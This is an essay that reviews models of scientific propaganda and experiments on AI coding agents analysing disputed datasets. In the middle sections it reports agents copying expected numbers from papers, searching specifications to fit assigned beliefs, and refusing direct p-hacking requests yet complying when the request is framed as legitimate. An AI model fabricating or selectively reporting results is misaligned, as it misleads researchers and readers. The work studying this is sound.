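| 0.08 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
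| 0.15 | 2.1 | 3.0 | 6.7 |

With a bias of 0.03 and 100 patients per study, the company gains trust almost 90 percent as fast as an honest colleague. At that bias, it starts to lose trust on average only when its studies have about 1,000 patients. At a bias of 0.08, about 150 are enough. The simulated doctors did better when studies were larger and, less obviously, when the company was more biased, because a large bias is easier to detect. A bias of 0.03 is harder to detect but still large enough to make the worse drug look better.

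Doctors who follow the rule also judge each report separately. They could catch much smaller biases by pooling each source's reports. For example, if a company ran 20 studies of 100 patients each with a bias of 0.03, the pooled result would typically be 2.7 standard errors too high, though hardly any of the studies would look odd alone. Similar patterns appear in real research. Holman and Bruner cite a 1994 study by Rochon and colleagues of 56 comparison trials funded by makers of anti-inflammatory drugs for arthritis. In all 56, the funder's drug was reported to be at least as good as the alternative.

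Doctors whom the company has already persuaded judge new results by their own mistaken beliefs. If a doctor thinks that B cures 58 percent of patients, a company report of 58 percent is what she expects. If an honest colleague tries B on 500 patients and reports 50 percent, that result is 3.6 standard errors below what the doctor expects, so she stops trusting the colleague. She can still trust colleagues who report on A. In some runs, a minority of doctors kept listening to both their colleagues and the company. A company therefore gains a lasting advantage if its results arrive before the honest ones.

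Distrust can also split a community with no biased members, as it did in O'Connor and Weatherall's model. Holman and Bruner still think something like their rule may be better than treating all equally well-designed trials alike. NICE, the British agency that advises on medical treatments, once considered giving less weight to industry-funded studies but decided against it.

### When the evidence keeps coming

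The doctors are vulnerable partly because they learn about B only by using it, but climate scientists get new temperature data every year whatever they believe. This helps explain why the contrarians that Lewandowsky and colleagues simulated delayed the scientific consensus on global warming but couldn't prevent it.

Everyone in that simulation starts with a credence of only 1 percent that the climate is changing. Each year, the agents calculate a temperature trend from their own data and hear five trends from others. Each trend multiplies their odds by

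10^(β − S),

where β is the trend in degrees per year and S is the agent's bias against warming. S is 0 for the scientists and 0.015 for the contrarians. Suppose that every trend shows a steady warming of 0.02 degrees a year. A scientist's odds then grow by about 32 percent a year, and it takes about 17 years for the scientist to think that climate change is more likely than not. A contrarian's odds grow by only 7 percent a year, so the same change of mind takes about 67 years.

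When Lewandowsky and colleagues removed the bias, the contrarians came to accept global warming even though they looked at only three years of data. Over the long run, even short trends point upwards more strongly than downwards.

The researchers then mixed scientists and contrarians in a community of 1,000. They made 3, 10 or 20 percent of the agents contrarians and varied how often the contrarians spoke, up to half of all communications. When contrarians made up 3 percent of both the community and the speakers, roughly their share among real climate scientists, they had almost no effect. In the other eight conditions, the contrarians delayed agreement among the scientists.

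The contrarians stayed unconvinced, even though in several of these conditions most of what they heard came from scientists. They applied their bias to every trend they heard, while the scientists accepted reported trends without adjustment. The simulation may understate the harm because the contrarians shared the trends they had calculated before applying their bias, so their colleagues were exposed only to the effects of their poor choice of data.

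Lewandowsky and colleagues call this influence on scientists "seepage". They suspect it happened after 1998, when contrarians claimed that global warming had paused. They see little or no statistical evidence for a pause, yet scientists published more than 200 papers on it. The simulation gives this idea of seepage only limited support. In the simulation, contrarians clearly affected the scientists during those years only if they supplied at least 20 percent of the communications.

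How much material the biased party has also matters. In Schöppl's model, the misleading agents eventually ran out of facts. The model extends NormAN, a framework for simulating how people exchange arguments. In each run, a network of causes and effects generates the facts. In one example, the question is whether a patient has lung cancer, and the facts include whether the patient smokes and whether an X-ray looks abnormal. The agents know how all these things are related, so they correctly interpret each fact they hear.

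Schöppl compared these "misleading" agents, who can look through the facts privately before choosing which to share, with "obfuscating" agents, who do honest research but start with the questions whose answers are likely to reveal the least. Each agent had about two contacts and could pass on one fact at a time. Three of the nine facts to discover revealed nothing about the hypothesis by themselves.

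When a quarter of the agents were obfuscating, the community's average error and disagreement rose from about the tenth step and had not quite returned to normal after 100 steps. Uninformative facts displaced useful ones, and the obfuscating agents sat between other agents who might otherwise have passed on more useful ones.

Misleading agents did more damage, even though about a fifth of the runs contained no misleading facts for them to share. In one run, two of the nine facts were misleading, but someone who knew all nine would have been about 89 percent sure of the true hypothesis. The two misleading facts spread so quickly that almost every agent came to doubt the true hypothesis. For a time, the agents agreed closely and were badly wrong, so an outsider who took agreement as a sign of truth would have been misled.

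Schöppl treats these results as a best case because the misleading agents can't create new evidence, whereas the company in Holman and Bruner's model produces more in every round.

### Funding scientists who already agree

A company can also bias a field without reporting any results. Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, describe this happening with drugs for irregular heartbeats. Because most heart attacks began with an irregular heartbeat, many doctors thought drugs that suppressed it would prevent heart attacks. The Harvard cardiologist Bernard Lown had proposed this, but warned that the drugs could make the problem worse and that most patients needed no treatment. His group tested drugs by whether patients survived. Other researchers, notably Joel Morganroth and Roger Winkle, measured whether the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, which took days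 or weeks instead of years.

Drug companies funded the researchers who used the faster method. The companies also arranged for Morganroth to chair a conference on how the FDA should evaluate the drugs. With this support, the researchers published a great deal, wrote textbooks and sat on FDA advisory panels, and other scientists adopted their method. When Winkle found signs of deadly side effects and began more rigorous studies, the companies cancelled his contracts.

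In 1989 a large randomised trial showed that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death. By one estimate, they had killed tens of thousands of people, and perhaps hundreds of thousands. The companies had changed which researchers had influence, without having to change what any of them believed. Morganroth's views had not changed after he began working with industry, and many industry-funded researchers helped lead the trial that revealed the danger.

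To check that this mechanism could work alone, Holman and Bruner simulated 20 scientists who choose between no treatment, with a true success rate of 0.50, and a drug with a rate of 0.45. Each scientist's method gives slightly different success rates for both, drawn at random around the true values. The scientists differ in productivity, running between 50 and 100 trials per round. Occasionally one leaves, and a newcomer adopts the method of an existing scientist. More productive scientists are more likely to pass on their methods.

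The company funds every scientist whose method makes the drug look better than it is by more than a set amount, such as 0.03. The money lets them run more trials but doesn't change their beliefs or methods. Suppose five of the 20 scientists qualify, and everyone would otherwise run 75 trials per round. If funding adds 100 trials for each of the five, their share of the field's data rises from 25 to 44 percent, and so does the chance that one of them trains any given newcomer. The newcomers they train then produce results that favour the drug as well.

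Even modest funding made the simulated community noticeably less likely to settle on the better option, and more funding reduced the likelihood further. Differences in method reduced accuracy even without the company, because some methods made the drug look better than no treatment. These differences also gave the company a range of methods to select from. When all the scientists used the same method, funding had no such effect.

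In a simulation by Holman and Bruner, adding an independent funding agency as a remedy for company influence made the scientific community less accurate. The agency supported every scientist who ran more than 75 trials per round, and company funding added 20 trials per round. A newcomer had a 50 percent chance of passing the agency's threshold without company money and a 90 percent chance with it. Most of the scientists whom the company chose therefore received agency funding as well, which gave them a second advantage. Many of the industry-funded heart researchers likewise held grants from the US National Institutes of Health.

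Independent funding helped considerably when the agency ignored the trials that industry had paid for. Scientists with and without company money then had the same chance of passing the threshold. Holman and Bruner expect resistance to such a policy, since funders would have to disregard real scientific work. But the usual safeguards, such as protecting whistle-blowers and guaranteeing researchers' freedom to publish, don't address the problem, because no individual researcher has done anything wrong.

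*Experimentation by Industrial Selection* deals with medicine, but the same process could affect other fields. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) warns that technology companies could shape research on their own products this way, as the scientists they fund gain prestige. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, looked for signs of this in 295 articles about social media from leading journals. About half had at least one author with recent ties to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft through funding, collaboration or employment. Only 21 percent of the authors had such ties, and the top 10 percent of authors accounted for 79 percent of the years of industry funding and collaboration.

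Authors with six or more papers in the sample almost always had ties to industry, and papers with such ties received about twice as much attention as the rest. Ties were especially common in research on why people share misinformation and rare in research on how platforms shape what happens on them. We would expect this pattern if companies supported work that draws attention to users instead of products. But companies may also seek out researchers who are already prominent, and company data may make some topics easier to study, so the pattern alone doesn't show that industry money changed the direction of the field.

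## How cheaply can AI produce a study that favours a chosen conclusion?

A propagandist who relies on biased production has to pay for each new result, so the price of a study limits how much misleading evidence they can add to a debate. AI has brought that price down to a few dollars for studies that analyse existing datasets. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) had AI agents analyse scientific datasets and report a finding. Each analysis took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68.

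Most of the experiments in this section used coding agents, programs in which a language model reads files, writes and runs code, and revises its work after seeing the results. Two widely used ones are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

### New experiments, re-analyses and fabricated studies

How much AI lowers the cost of a study depends on where the data come from. Researchers running a new experiment have to collect their own data. In a drug trial, they must still recruit patients, treat them and wait to see what happens, however quickly an agent can analyse the results. Experiments done entirely on a computer are an exception, because an agent can run them itself.

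A re-analysis uses data that someone else has already collected, so the expensive part of the research is finished before the agents start. For one of their questions, Miao and colleagues used surveys of roughly 152,000 people carried out between 1985 and 2016. The remaining work was to choose the variables, write the code and interpret the output, which agents now do quickly. *AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding* (2026) gave six models 40 statistical programming tasks. Chatbots that only wrote code succeeded 84 percent of the time, while agents that could also run and revise it succeeded 97 percent.

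Other projects report similar prices. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Automated Computational Reproducibility Checks*, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reproduce published results. A typical run with the original code took about 7 minutes and cost $1.92. Without the code, a typical run took 18 minutes and cost $2.97, and the model completed only 41 percent of the tasks correctly. Agents can also write complete papers. Digital Humanities Now's *Claude Code 35* (2026) describes 651 that agents produced from real data without human guidance.

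Fabricating a study, by reporting data that nobody collected, never required much money. AI reduces the work of writing a convincing paper, but the risk of exposure remains. Scientific American's *Hey ChatGPT, write me a fictional paper* reports on a test of how language models respond to requests, from naive to malicious, for help with dubious papers. Matt Spick, a biomedical scientist who studies low-quality papers linked to AI, said the models' "guard rails are easily circumvented".

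AI agents sometimes fabricate results without being asked to. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code and Codex 221 tasks based on published studies. Ten of the tasks were missing data or code, so the correct answer was that the result could not be reproduced. Both agents got all ten right when they had only the study's files. When they also had the published paper, accuracy on these tasks fell to 63 percent for Claude Code and 90 percent for Codex, because the agents tended to copy the expected numbers from the paper.

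The researchers then told the agents to favour analyses that matched the paper. Codex's accuracy on the ten tasks fell further, to 60 percent, but Claude Code's was 70 percent, slightly higher than with the paper alone. Access to the answer, rather than the instruction to match it, seems to have lowered Claude Code's accuracy, though ten tasks are too few to be sure.

Re-analysis of existing data is the kind of study that AI has most clearly made cheap. It also suits a propagandist, because anyone who checks the study will find real data and working code.

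### Why one dataset can support many conclusions

A specification is one complete choice of variables, sample, controls and statistical model. Controls are other factors that the analysis tries to hold constant, such as age or income.

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether immigration reduces public support for the welfare state. A long-running international survey has six measures of support. The analyst can measure immigration by the number of immigrants living in a country, the number arriving, or the change in the number arriving. If there are also three reasonable samples of countries and two ways to handle differences between countries, the analyst has 6 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 108 possible specifications, even before choosing control variables.

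Honest researchers who make such choices independently often reach different conclusions. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) cites a study in which 29 teams used the same data to test whether football referees were more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty found statistically significant evidence of bias, and nine did not.

A specification search takes advantage of this variety. The analyst tries many specifications and reports one that gives the wanted result. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its p-value is 0.05 or less. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect. If there is no effect and an analyst runs k independent tests, the chance that at least one is significant is

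1 − 0.95^k.

If there is no real effect, the chance that at least one of 20 independent tests is significant at the 5 percent level is 64 percent. For 100 tests it is more than 99 percent. If the result also has to point in a chosen direction, the chances are about 40 and 92 percent. Different analyses of the same data tend to give similar answers, so a real search succeeds less often than this, but still much more often than a single test.

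A search for patterns can mislead people even if nobody wants a particular answer. In *The era of the statisticAIn?*, Kucharski gave Claude Code a 100-person behavioural dataset and asked whether it contained any interesting patterns. The agent compared all pairs of variables and reported that people with more education took part in fewer leisure activities, with a p-value of 0.019. Among 50 pairs of unrelated variables, we would expect about one to have a p-value that low by chance.

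Even a mild preference for stronger results can produce more false positives. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) gives the example of an agent that chooses between two analyses and reports the first with probability 1 − p, where p is that analysis's p-value. The agent would report the first analysis 95 percent of the time if its p-value were 0.05, and half the time if it were 0.5. If there is no real effect, 9.75 percent of the reported results from the first analysis will be significant, almost twice the expected 5 percent.

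### Agents with opposing beliefs

In July 2026, Miao and colleagues tested whether telling agents what to believe would change their findings. They chose four disputed questions: how immigration affects support for the welfare state, how coffee affects health, how social media affects teenagers' mental health, and how the balance of two groups of gut bacteria affects body weight. For each question they wrote two personas, which are short descriptions of a researcher and what they believe. For example, one might describe a researcher who thinks coffee is good for people, and the other a researcher who thinks it is harmful.

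All the agents working on a question received the same data and were told to analyse them rigorously, but none was told to reach a particular result. Each agent was Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6. It tried ten specifications in each of ten rounds, could see all its earlier results, and then chose one of the 100 specifications as its finding. The experiment used 20 agents per persona and produced 160 reports.

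The agents' findings tended to match their assigned beliefs on all four questions. For immigration, the researchers could compare the agents with 42 human teams that had analysed data from the same survey. The teams estimated how much support for the welfare state changed when the immigrant share of the population rose by one percentage point. Estimates from pro- and anti-immigration teams differed by an average of 2.8 percentage points. Estimates from agents assigned those views differed by 2.0 points, or 72 percent of the human gap.

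The average Z statistics of the two groups of agents differed by 5.7, compared with 0.6 for the human teams. A Z statistic is an estimate divided by its standard error, and it measures how far a result stands out from chance variation. A reader who relied on statistical significance would therefore have seen a much sharper conflict among the agents' results than among the human teams'.

Miao and colleagues also shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years, which removed any real relation between immigration and support for the welfare state. The agents still reached opposing conclusions. The gap shrank to 0.8 points, 40 percent of its original size, and what remained could only have come from the agents' choices.

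### How the bias enters

The researchers recorded every specification, so they could see when the agents began to diverge. In the first round, agents with opposing beliefs got nearly identical results. The gap then grew each round as the agents used earlier results to decide what to try next.

Two agents' notes show how this happened. Both had found that a simple analysis linked immigration to slightly lower support for the welfare state. The anti-immigration agent treated this as evidence for its view. The pro-immigration agent suspected that other differences between countries explained the link and planned to adjust for them. Such checks are good practice, but which results an agent checked depended on its beliefs.

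Specifications that measured immigration by the stock of immigrants were much more likely to give negative results, while those that used the flow favoured positive ones. The odds of using the flow were about twice as high for pro-immigration agents as for anti-immigration agents. In general, agents tried more of the specifications that tended to support their assigned belief.

The agents then chose which result to report. On every question, the result they chose was closer to their assigned belief than the average result from the tenth round. Exploration and the selection that followed therefore both added substantial bias.

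The researchers repeated the immigration experiment with Codex running GPT-5.4 and found similar gaps. They also found similar gaps when every agent had to use the same measures of immigration and support for the welfare state. This suggests that the remaining choices, such as the sample, the controls and the statistical model, were enough to let the agents' results diverge.

### Could a reviewer tell?

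An AI reviewer, also running GPT-5.4, checked the 160 reports for methodological errors serious enough to make a result untrustworthy, and passed 137 of them (86 percent). Reports from opposing sides passed at similar rates. The results above include only the reports that passed.

People with doctoral-level training in statistics or related fields then reviewed 40 of the analyses without knowing that an AI had produced them. Three people judged each analysis, and a majority of the three passed 31 of the 40 (78 percent). Individual reviewers passed 69 percent on average and often disagreed with each other.

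These pass rates don't show that 86 or 78 percent of the analyses were correct. Another AI agent had already checked the reports and repaired some of their statistics. The reviewers also saw only a summary of the final specification, with about as much detail as a typical published paper. They could judge whether the specification was reasonable, but not whether the agent had chosen it from 100 because of its result. To judge that, Miao and colleagues propose the m-value, which compares a reported result with those of many other reasonable analyses.

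In a study dated March 2026, Bertran and colleagues ran 4,946 analyses using Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. An AI auditor read the full record of each run, including the code and intermediate results. It passed 67 percent of the runs and rejected the rest for problems such as invented results or estimates of the wrong quantity.

The agents tested one hypothesis on each of three datasets: the red-card data, a randomised trial of AI assistance for programmers, and American surveys of television viewing and political opinion. The researchers specified in advance which quantity to estimate and gave each agent one of five personas. One persona was neutral, one expected the hypothesis to be false, and one expected it to be true. The other two were told to look for supporting evidence, one more forcefully than the other.

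The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher with the most confirmation-seeking persona than with the most sceptical one, depending on the dataset. Giving the AI agents a belief alone made only a modest difference, and most of the shift came from telling them to search for support.

The audit rejected more than half of the runs by confirmation-seeking agents, compared with 21 to 23 percent of runs by the other agents. This narrowed the gap between the personas but didn't close it.

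The audit also added little to the cost of a favourable study. With the most confirmation-seeking persona, 57 percent of runs failed, so someone would need an average of 2.3 runs to get one that passed, compared with 1.3 for the neutral persona. An accepted analysis would therefore cost less than twice as much with the most confirmation-seeking persona as with the neutral one, and a few dollars would still be enough.

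### Evidence that agents resist

In February 2026, Asher, Malzahn and colleagues published a working paper called *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?*. P-hacking means trying different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. The two AI agents analysed four published political science datasets that had shown little or no effect. The researchers varied how they described the research and how strongly they pressed for a significant result.

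According to Balani and Panda's *Reporting Under Pressure* (2026), two AI agents kept their estimates stable under ordinary instructions. When researchers asked directly for significant results, the agents refused and called the request scientific misconduct. But they searched systematically through specifications when a request made this misconduct sound like good statistical practice.

The search inflated results more when the research design left more choices open. *Methods Matter* (Brodeur, Cook and Heyes, 2018) found a similar pattern in human research. It examined 13,440 hypothesis tests from leading economics journals and found much less p-hacking in randomised trials than in some more flexible methods. But a randomised design doesn't always protect against a determined search. In the experiment by Bertran and colleagues, the largest shift, 66 points, came from the randomised trial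 of AI assistance for programmers.

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues returned to the question of immigration and the welfare state in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (June 2026). They separated an agent's estimates from the conclusion it drew from them. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, and Codex, running GPT-5.5, each analysed the data 20 times under each set of instructions.

Telling the agents to believe that immigration reduces support for the welfare state had almost no effect on their average estimates. The number of runs that supported the hypothesis rose from two to five for Claude Code and from three to four for Codex, changes small enough to be due to chance.

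The researchers then told the agents to explore defensible approaches and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis. Claude Code's estimates again changed little, but it supported the hypothesis in 18 of 20 runs, up from two. The number for Codex rose only from three to five.

Claude Code's plans help explain the change. Under the original instructions, Claude Code stated in many of its plans what would count as support, such as significant negative results for at least four of the six measures. When told to favour the hypothesis, it more often left out such a rule, but it rarely weakened a rule it had stated. At least ten of the 12 runs without a rule ended in support for the hypothesis.

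The instruction hardly changed the full set of estimates, but someone who read only the conclusions would have thought the evidence had reversed. The stable estimates offer less protection than they seem to, because under the original instructions Claude Code produced about 53 estimates per run, and roughly ten of them were negative and statistically significant. Anyone who wanted support for the hypothesis could have reported only those ten without asking the agent to change its analysis.

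In a separate test, Balani and Panda found that instructions can also lead a language model to create unwarranted doubt. They gave a model fixed summaries of statistical results and collected 480 interpretations. Told to be as critical as possible about a genuine effect, the model wrongly cast doubt on it in 97 percent of responses. Told to look for reasons to believe a result from a well-powered study that had found no effect, it never wrongly claimed an effect, though its tone became more positive in 90 percent of responses. Another AI model judged the responses, so the exact percentages are uncertain. A company that wants to delay regulation, as the tobacco companies did, may only need to make a real finding look doubtful.

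### Why the experiments disagree

The experiments by Miao and colleagues and by Alizadeh and colleagues seem to conflict. Both used data from the same survey to study immigration, but a stated belief changed the findings in only one experiment.

The results differ partly because the two studies measured different things. Miao and colleagues compared the single result that each agent chose to report. Alizadeh and colleagues averaged all the estimates from each run, which would hide any bias in the choice of a final result. Alizadeh and colleagues also compared agents with an anti-immigration belief to agents with none, while Miao and colleagues compared two opposing beliefs. We expect opposing beliefs to produce a larger gap.

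The experiments also differed in how much their agents searched. Miao and colleagues required every agent to try 100 specifications and use the earlier results to plan the later ones. Their agents barely differed in the first round, so a shorter experiment might have found almost no effect of belief. In the other experiments, the agents decided how much to search. Codex tried an average of only about 18 specifications per run in the experiment by Alizadeh and colleagues.

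Newer models may also be harder to influence with a stated belief. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Bertran and colleagues used older models than Miao and colleagues did and still found that a stated belief had only modest effects. The design of the task probably matters more, though the experiments differed in too many ways to tell how much each difference contributed.

The results are more consistent when someone asks an agent to search for support for a conclusion. A direct request for misconduct may fail, but a request that sounds legitimate often works. Telling agents to look for support shifted their conclusions much more than giving them a belief did, except for Codex in the experiment by Alizadeh and colleagues. A person who wants a particular conclusion can also ask for many ordinary analyses and publish only the favourable ones, so that no single request gives the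 agent a reason to refuse.

### Tests on newer models

*Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) distinguishes how well an analyst can find the truth from how much anything other than evidence influences the conclusion. Newer agents are better at the technical work, but that alone doesn't stop them from selecting results.

In November 2026, Gunsilius and colleagues gave four recent agents simulated datasets in which every true effect was zero and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". The agents reported a statistically significant result between 54 and 98 percent of the time, depending on the model, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 54 percent and GPT-6.1-Sol at 88 percent. A single test chosen in advance would have been significant about 5 percent of the time.

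These figures show how easily an agent can find a significant effect, but not how easily it can support a chosen conclusion. The agents could pick whichever effect looked strongest, while a propagandist needs a result about a particular product or policy. Gunsilius and colleagues also report that the latest models seem robust to personas like those Miao and colleagues used. Even if a stated belief no longer sways a model, an open-ended request for something compelling can still lead it to produce misleading results.

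The researchers also reran each agent on random subsets of a real dataset to see whether it chose the same analysis more often when that analysis gave a strong result. On data from a well-known study of the minimum wage, GPT-6.1-Sol was nearly twice as likely to report its chosen analysis when the result looked favourable, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 consistently chose the same specification. On the immigration data, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to limit its own search, yet it chose its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant.

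Some agents also adjusted their p-values for the number of analyses they had tried. This didn't solve the problem, because they had looked at the data before deciding which analyses to count. Someone who didn't ask for anything improper can therefore receive a misleading result, along with a report describing the steps taken to avoid one.

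## What do the models predict when favourable studies become cheap?

The models of propaganda date from before AI agents could run a study for a few dollars. No published model seems to include both cheap AI-generated studies and a propagandist in a network. The closest is Kuhle's (2026) model in *AI-Augmented Research*, in which many papers repeat the errors of one AI system but nobody intends to mislead. We can still get predictions by putting the new costs into the existing models, as long as we distinguish these extensions from the modelers' own results.

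| What AI changes | What this affects in the models | Where the prediction comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Each study costs less | How many studies the propagandist can attempt | New calculation |
| Honest scientists publish more studies | How many spurious results the propagandist can share | New calculation |
| New author names cost almost nothing | How well readers can learn whom to trust | New argument |
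| Papers multiply faster than readers | How much research anyone checks | Published models |
| Many scientists use the same AI | How varied and independent their work is | Published models |

### The price of cancelling honest research

Suppose again that B succeeds 55 percent of the time, that readers think the rate could instead be 45 percent, and that every study has ten trials. An honest study adds about 0.20 to a reader's log-odds on average. Each study a propagandist runs has a 26 percent chance of producing a result against B, and such a result subtracts about 0.61 on average. The propagandist hides all the other results, so each study they run subtracts an average of 0.26 × 0.61, or about 0.16.

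Ten honest studies add 2.0, so the propagandist needs about 13 attempts to cancel them. At the $1.68 that Miao and colleagues paid for each AI analysis, 13 attempts cost about $22. Of these attempts, readers see only the three or four that came out against B.

The price rises steeply with the size of the studies.

| Trials per study | Attempts needed to cancel ten honest studies of the same size | Cost at $1.68 per attempt |
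|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13 | $22 |
| 100 | 122 | $205 |
| 1,000 | About 154,000 | About $260,000 |

These figures extend the model of Weatherall and colleagues, who gave their propagandist a budget of trials instead of money. But the $1.68 was the cost of re-analysing existing data, while every study in the model consists of new trials. If each patient in a drug trial cost $1,000, the 13 attempts would cost $130,000 however cheaply an agent analysed the results.

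Thirteen re-analyses of one dataset contain no new trials, so a reader who knows where the data came from shouldn't count them as 13 studies. The $22 figure therefore holds only for readers who treat re-analyses as independent. Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026) point out in *Phantom Evidence* that results that share a source of error soon stop adding evidence. By the standard formula for equally correlated results, n results with a correlation of ρ provide as much evidence as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. If the correlation is 0.5, a hundred results provide about as much evidence as two independent ones.

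The model leaves out one advantage that re-analysis gives a propagandist. In the model, studies mislead by chance, and chance matters less as studies get larger. Re-analyses also differ because analysts make different choices, and those differences can remain however large the dataset is. Miao and colleagues' agents reached opposing conclusions about immigration from surveys of roughly 152,000 people. The protection that large studies provide in the table may therefore not extend to re-analyses.

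Readers who suspect selection can discount what they see. Kamitani and Shirakawa measure the strength of a convincing result by comparing how likely it would be if the claim were true and if it were false. A single ten-trial study comes out against B about 50 percent of the time if B is the worse option and 26 percent of the time if B is better, a ratio of 1.9. After 13 attempts, a propagandist will have at least one such study more than 99.9 percent of the time if B is worse and 98 percent of the time if B is better. The ratio falls to 1.02, so the reader learns almost nothing from the fact that the propagandist has an unfavourable study. But the reader needs to know roughly how many attempts there were to make this correction, and the propagandist has no reason to reveal the number.

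### More studies for the propagandist to search

Honest scientists can use the same tools to publish more, which gives a propagandist who shares selectively more results to choose from. Suppose a field produces 12 ten-trial studies of B per round, and a policy maker has time to read ten of them. Together, those ten contain on average ten more successes than failures. The propagandist, choosing from all 12, can share results with about 9.5 more failures than successes in total, so the policy maker still moves slowly towards the truth.

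Suppose AI lets the field run ten times as many trials. If scientists use them for 120 studies of ten trials and the policy maker still reads ten studies, the propagandist can pass on a surplus of about 95 failures against the same ten successes. If scientists instead run 12 studies of 100 trials, the ten studies the policy maker reads have a surplus of about 100 successes, and the propagandist can counter with only about ten failures. The extra trials can therefore help either side, depending on how scientists divide them among studies.

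Limiting the number of studies the propagandist can send would not help much, though it may seem unrealistic that a policy maker with time for only ten studies would also read everything the propagandist sends. A spurious ten-trial study has about three more failures than successes, so four of them are enough to outweigh ten typical honest studies.

### New names and old reputations

The doctors in Holman and Bruner's second model learned how much to trust each source from its record. This worked only because every source kept the same name. If a company publishes each study under a different name, no name builds up a record that could reveal the bias. Even heavily biased studies can then mislead the doctors, because the company can drop a name before their distrust of it matters.

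A company can also gain trust by appearing under several names. If a doctor trusts nine colleagues and one company equally, the company gets 10 percent of the weight. If the company appears as ten separate sources, it gets 10/19 of the weight, or 53 percent. Holman and Bruner did not study this case, since their model keeps the number of sources fixed. Inventing a researcher with a plausible list of papers used to take a lot of work.

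Readers could respond by ignoring authors they don't know. Kuhle's model shows what this would cost. Each author in it has a reputation, which is the probability that a paper of theirs is correct. A reader gains V from using a correct paper, loses D from using an incorrect one, and pays c to check a paper first. Checking is worthwhile only for authors whose reputation lies between

c / V and 1 − c / D.

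Readers ignore authors below this range and trust those above it without checking. If V is 1 and D is 2, readers check authors with reputations from 0.2 to 0.9 when the checking cost is 0.2, but only those from 0.5 to 0.75 when it is 0.5. Once the cost reaches two thirds, they check nobody, trust every author with a reputation above two thirds and ignore the rest.

When papers become easier to write, checking them becomes harder because more papers compete for the same limited attention. In the extreme case where writing takes no effort, the share of papers that readers check falls towards zero, and a paper's influence depends only on who wrote it.

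Invented authors would gain nothing from such readers, but honest newcomers wouldn't either. Propagandists would do better to support well-known scientists whose work already favours their position, since readers no longer check it. Kuhle's model contains no propagandist, but it suggests that industrial selection could become more valuable when papers become easy to produce.

### Who checks all these papers?

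Writing a plausible paper used to take expertise and months of work, which kept many unreliable papers from appearing. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*, argues that AI has weakened this filter without making papers comparably easy to verify. An author produces a paper once, but everyone who wants to verify it has to find its claims, trace the evidence for each and work out what it assumes. Ma doubts that better AI alone will solve this, because paper mills can keep using unreliable systems as long as journals and employers reward papers that merely look sound.

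The supply of reviewers already seems limited. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) cites figures from a major submission system, where reviewers accepted 43 percent of invitations in 2018 and 22 percent in 2024. Invitations more than doubled over the same period, so the number of acceptances probably changed little. Most of this happened before AI could do much research, but it left journals with little spare capacity.

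In Achim's own model, journals could check papers less when research becomes easier to produce. Researchers know how good their work is, but the journal editor can see only how ambitious each paper is, and uses this to decide how thoroughly reviewers should examine it. When ambitious papers are hard to produce, weaker researchers have little reason to imitate them, so ambition is a useful sign of quality.

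As papers become easier to produce, weak researchers are more tempted to imitate strong ones. To discourage this, the editor has to demand even more ambitious papers from strong researchers, and these take longer to review. The editor also has to give strong papers less scrutiny than they deserve and weak papers more, because otherwise weak researchers would gain more from imitation. Reviewers in the model decide how much time to volunteer based on how much knowledge each hour helps to establish, so they offer fewer hours when that amount falls.

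Past a certain point, the amount of verified knowledge stops growing and may fall, even though the editor makes the best possible decisions. If the editor could see each paper's quality directly, the same technical progress would never reduce verified knowledge. The problem therefore arises because papers are easy to produce and their quality is hidden. Better initial screening, faster verification and submission fees can all reduce it.

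A propagandist also benefits when a study's quality is hidden. *Certification under Cheap Generation* (2026) distinguishes papers that report research nobody performed from papers by AI systems that ran their experiments. Integrity checks can catch the first kind, while reviewers have to judge whether the second kind matters. A selectively published study would pass both tests if someone ran it and it addressed an important question, but it would still mislead readers because the propagandist left out other studies.

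### When everyone uses the same AI

Readers who can't keep up with a field might ask an AI to summarise it. Kuhle models a summary that reports the majority answer among all the papers on a yes-or-no question. Careful authors each find the right answer with probability q, independently of each other. The authors of the remaining papers, a share s of the total, all repeat the answer of the same AI. When that AI is wrong, correct papers make up q(1 − s) of the literature, so they form a majority only if

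s < 1 − 1/(2q).

If careful papers are right 80 percent of the time, the summary repeats the AI's mistakes once copied answers exceed 37.5 percent of the literature. Kuhle doesn't apply this rule to propagandists, but we can. Of ten careful papers, eight would typically be right and two wrong, so a propagandist could reverse the majority by adding seven papers that support the wrong answer. A summary that weighted papers by size and quality, or traced them to their data, would be harder to manipulate.

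The threshold falls further if journals use the AI to select papers. If it accepts every paper that agrees with its own answer but only half of those that disagree, copied papers determine the summary once they exceed about 17 percent of submissions. If it accepts fewer than a quarter of the papers that disagree, the summary matches its answer even when nobody has copied it. Kuhle suggests that summaries should also draw on unreviewed preprints, which would restore the original threshold of 37.5 percent.

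Shared AI systems can also make scientists choose similar methods. In *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026) simulated 100 scientists who each made 20 yes-or-no decisions about how to study a problem. The value of each decision depended on several of the others. In each round, a scientist could copy a successful neighbour, try changing one decision within their own expertise, or ask an AI for advice about the 10 decisions that computers could help with.

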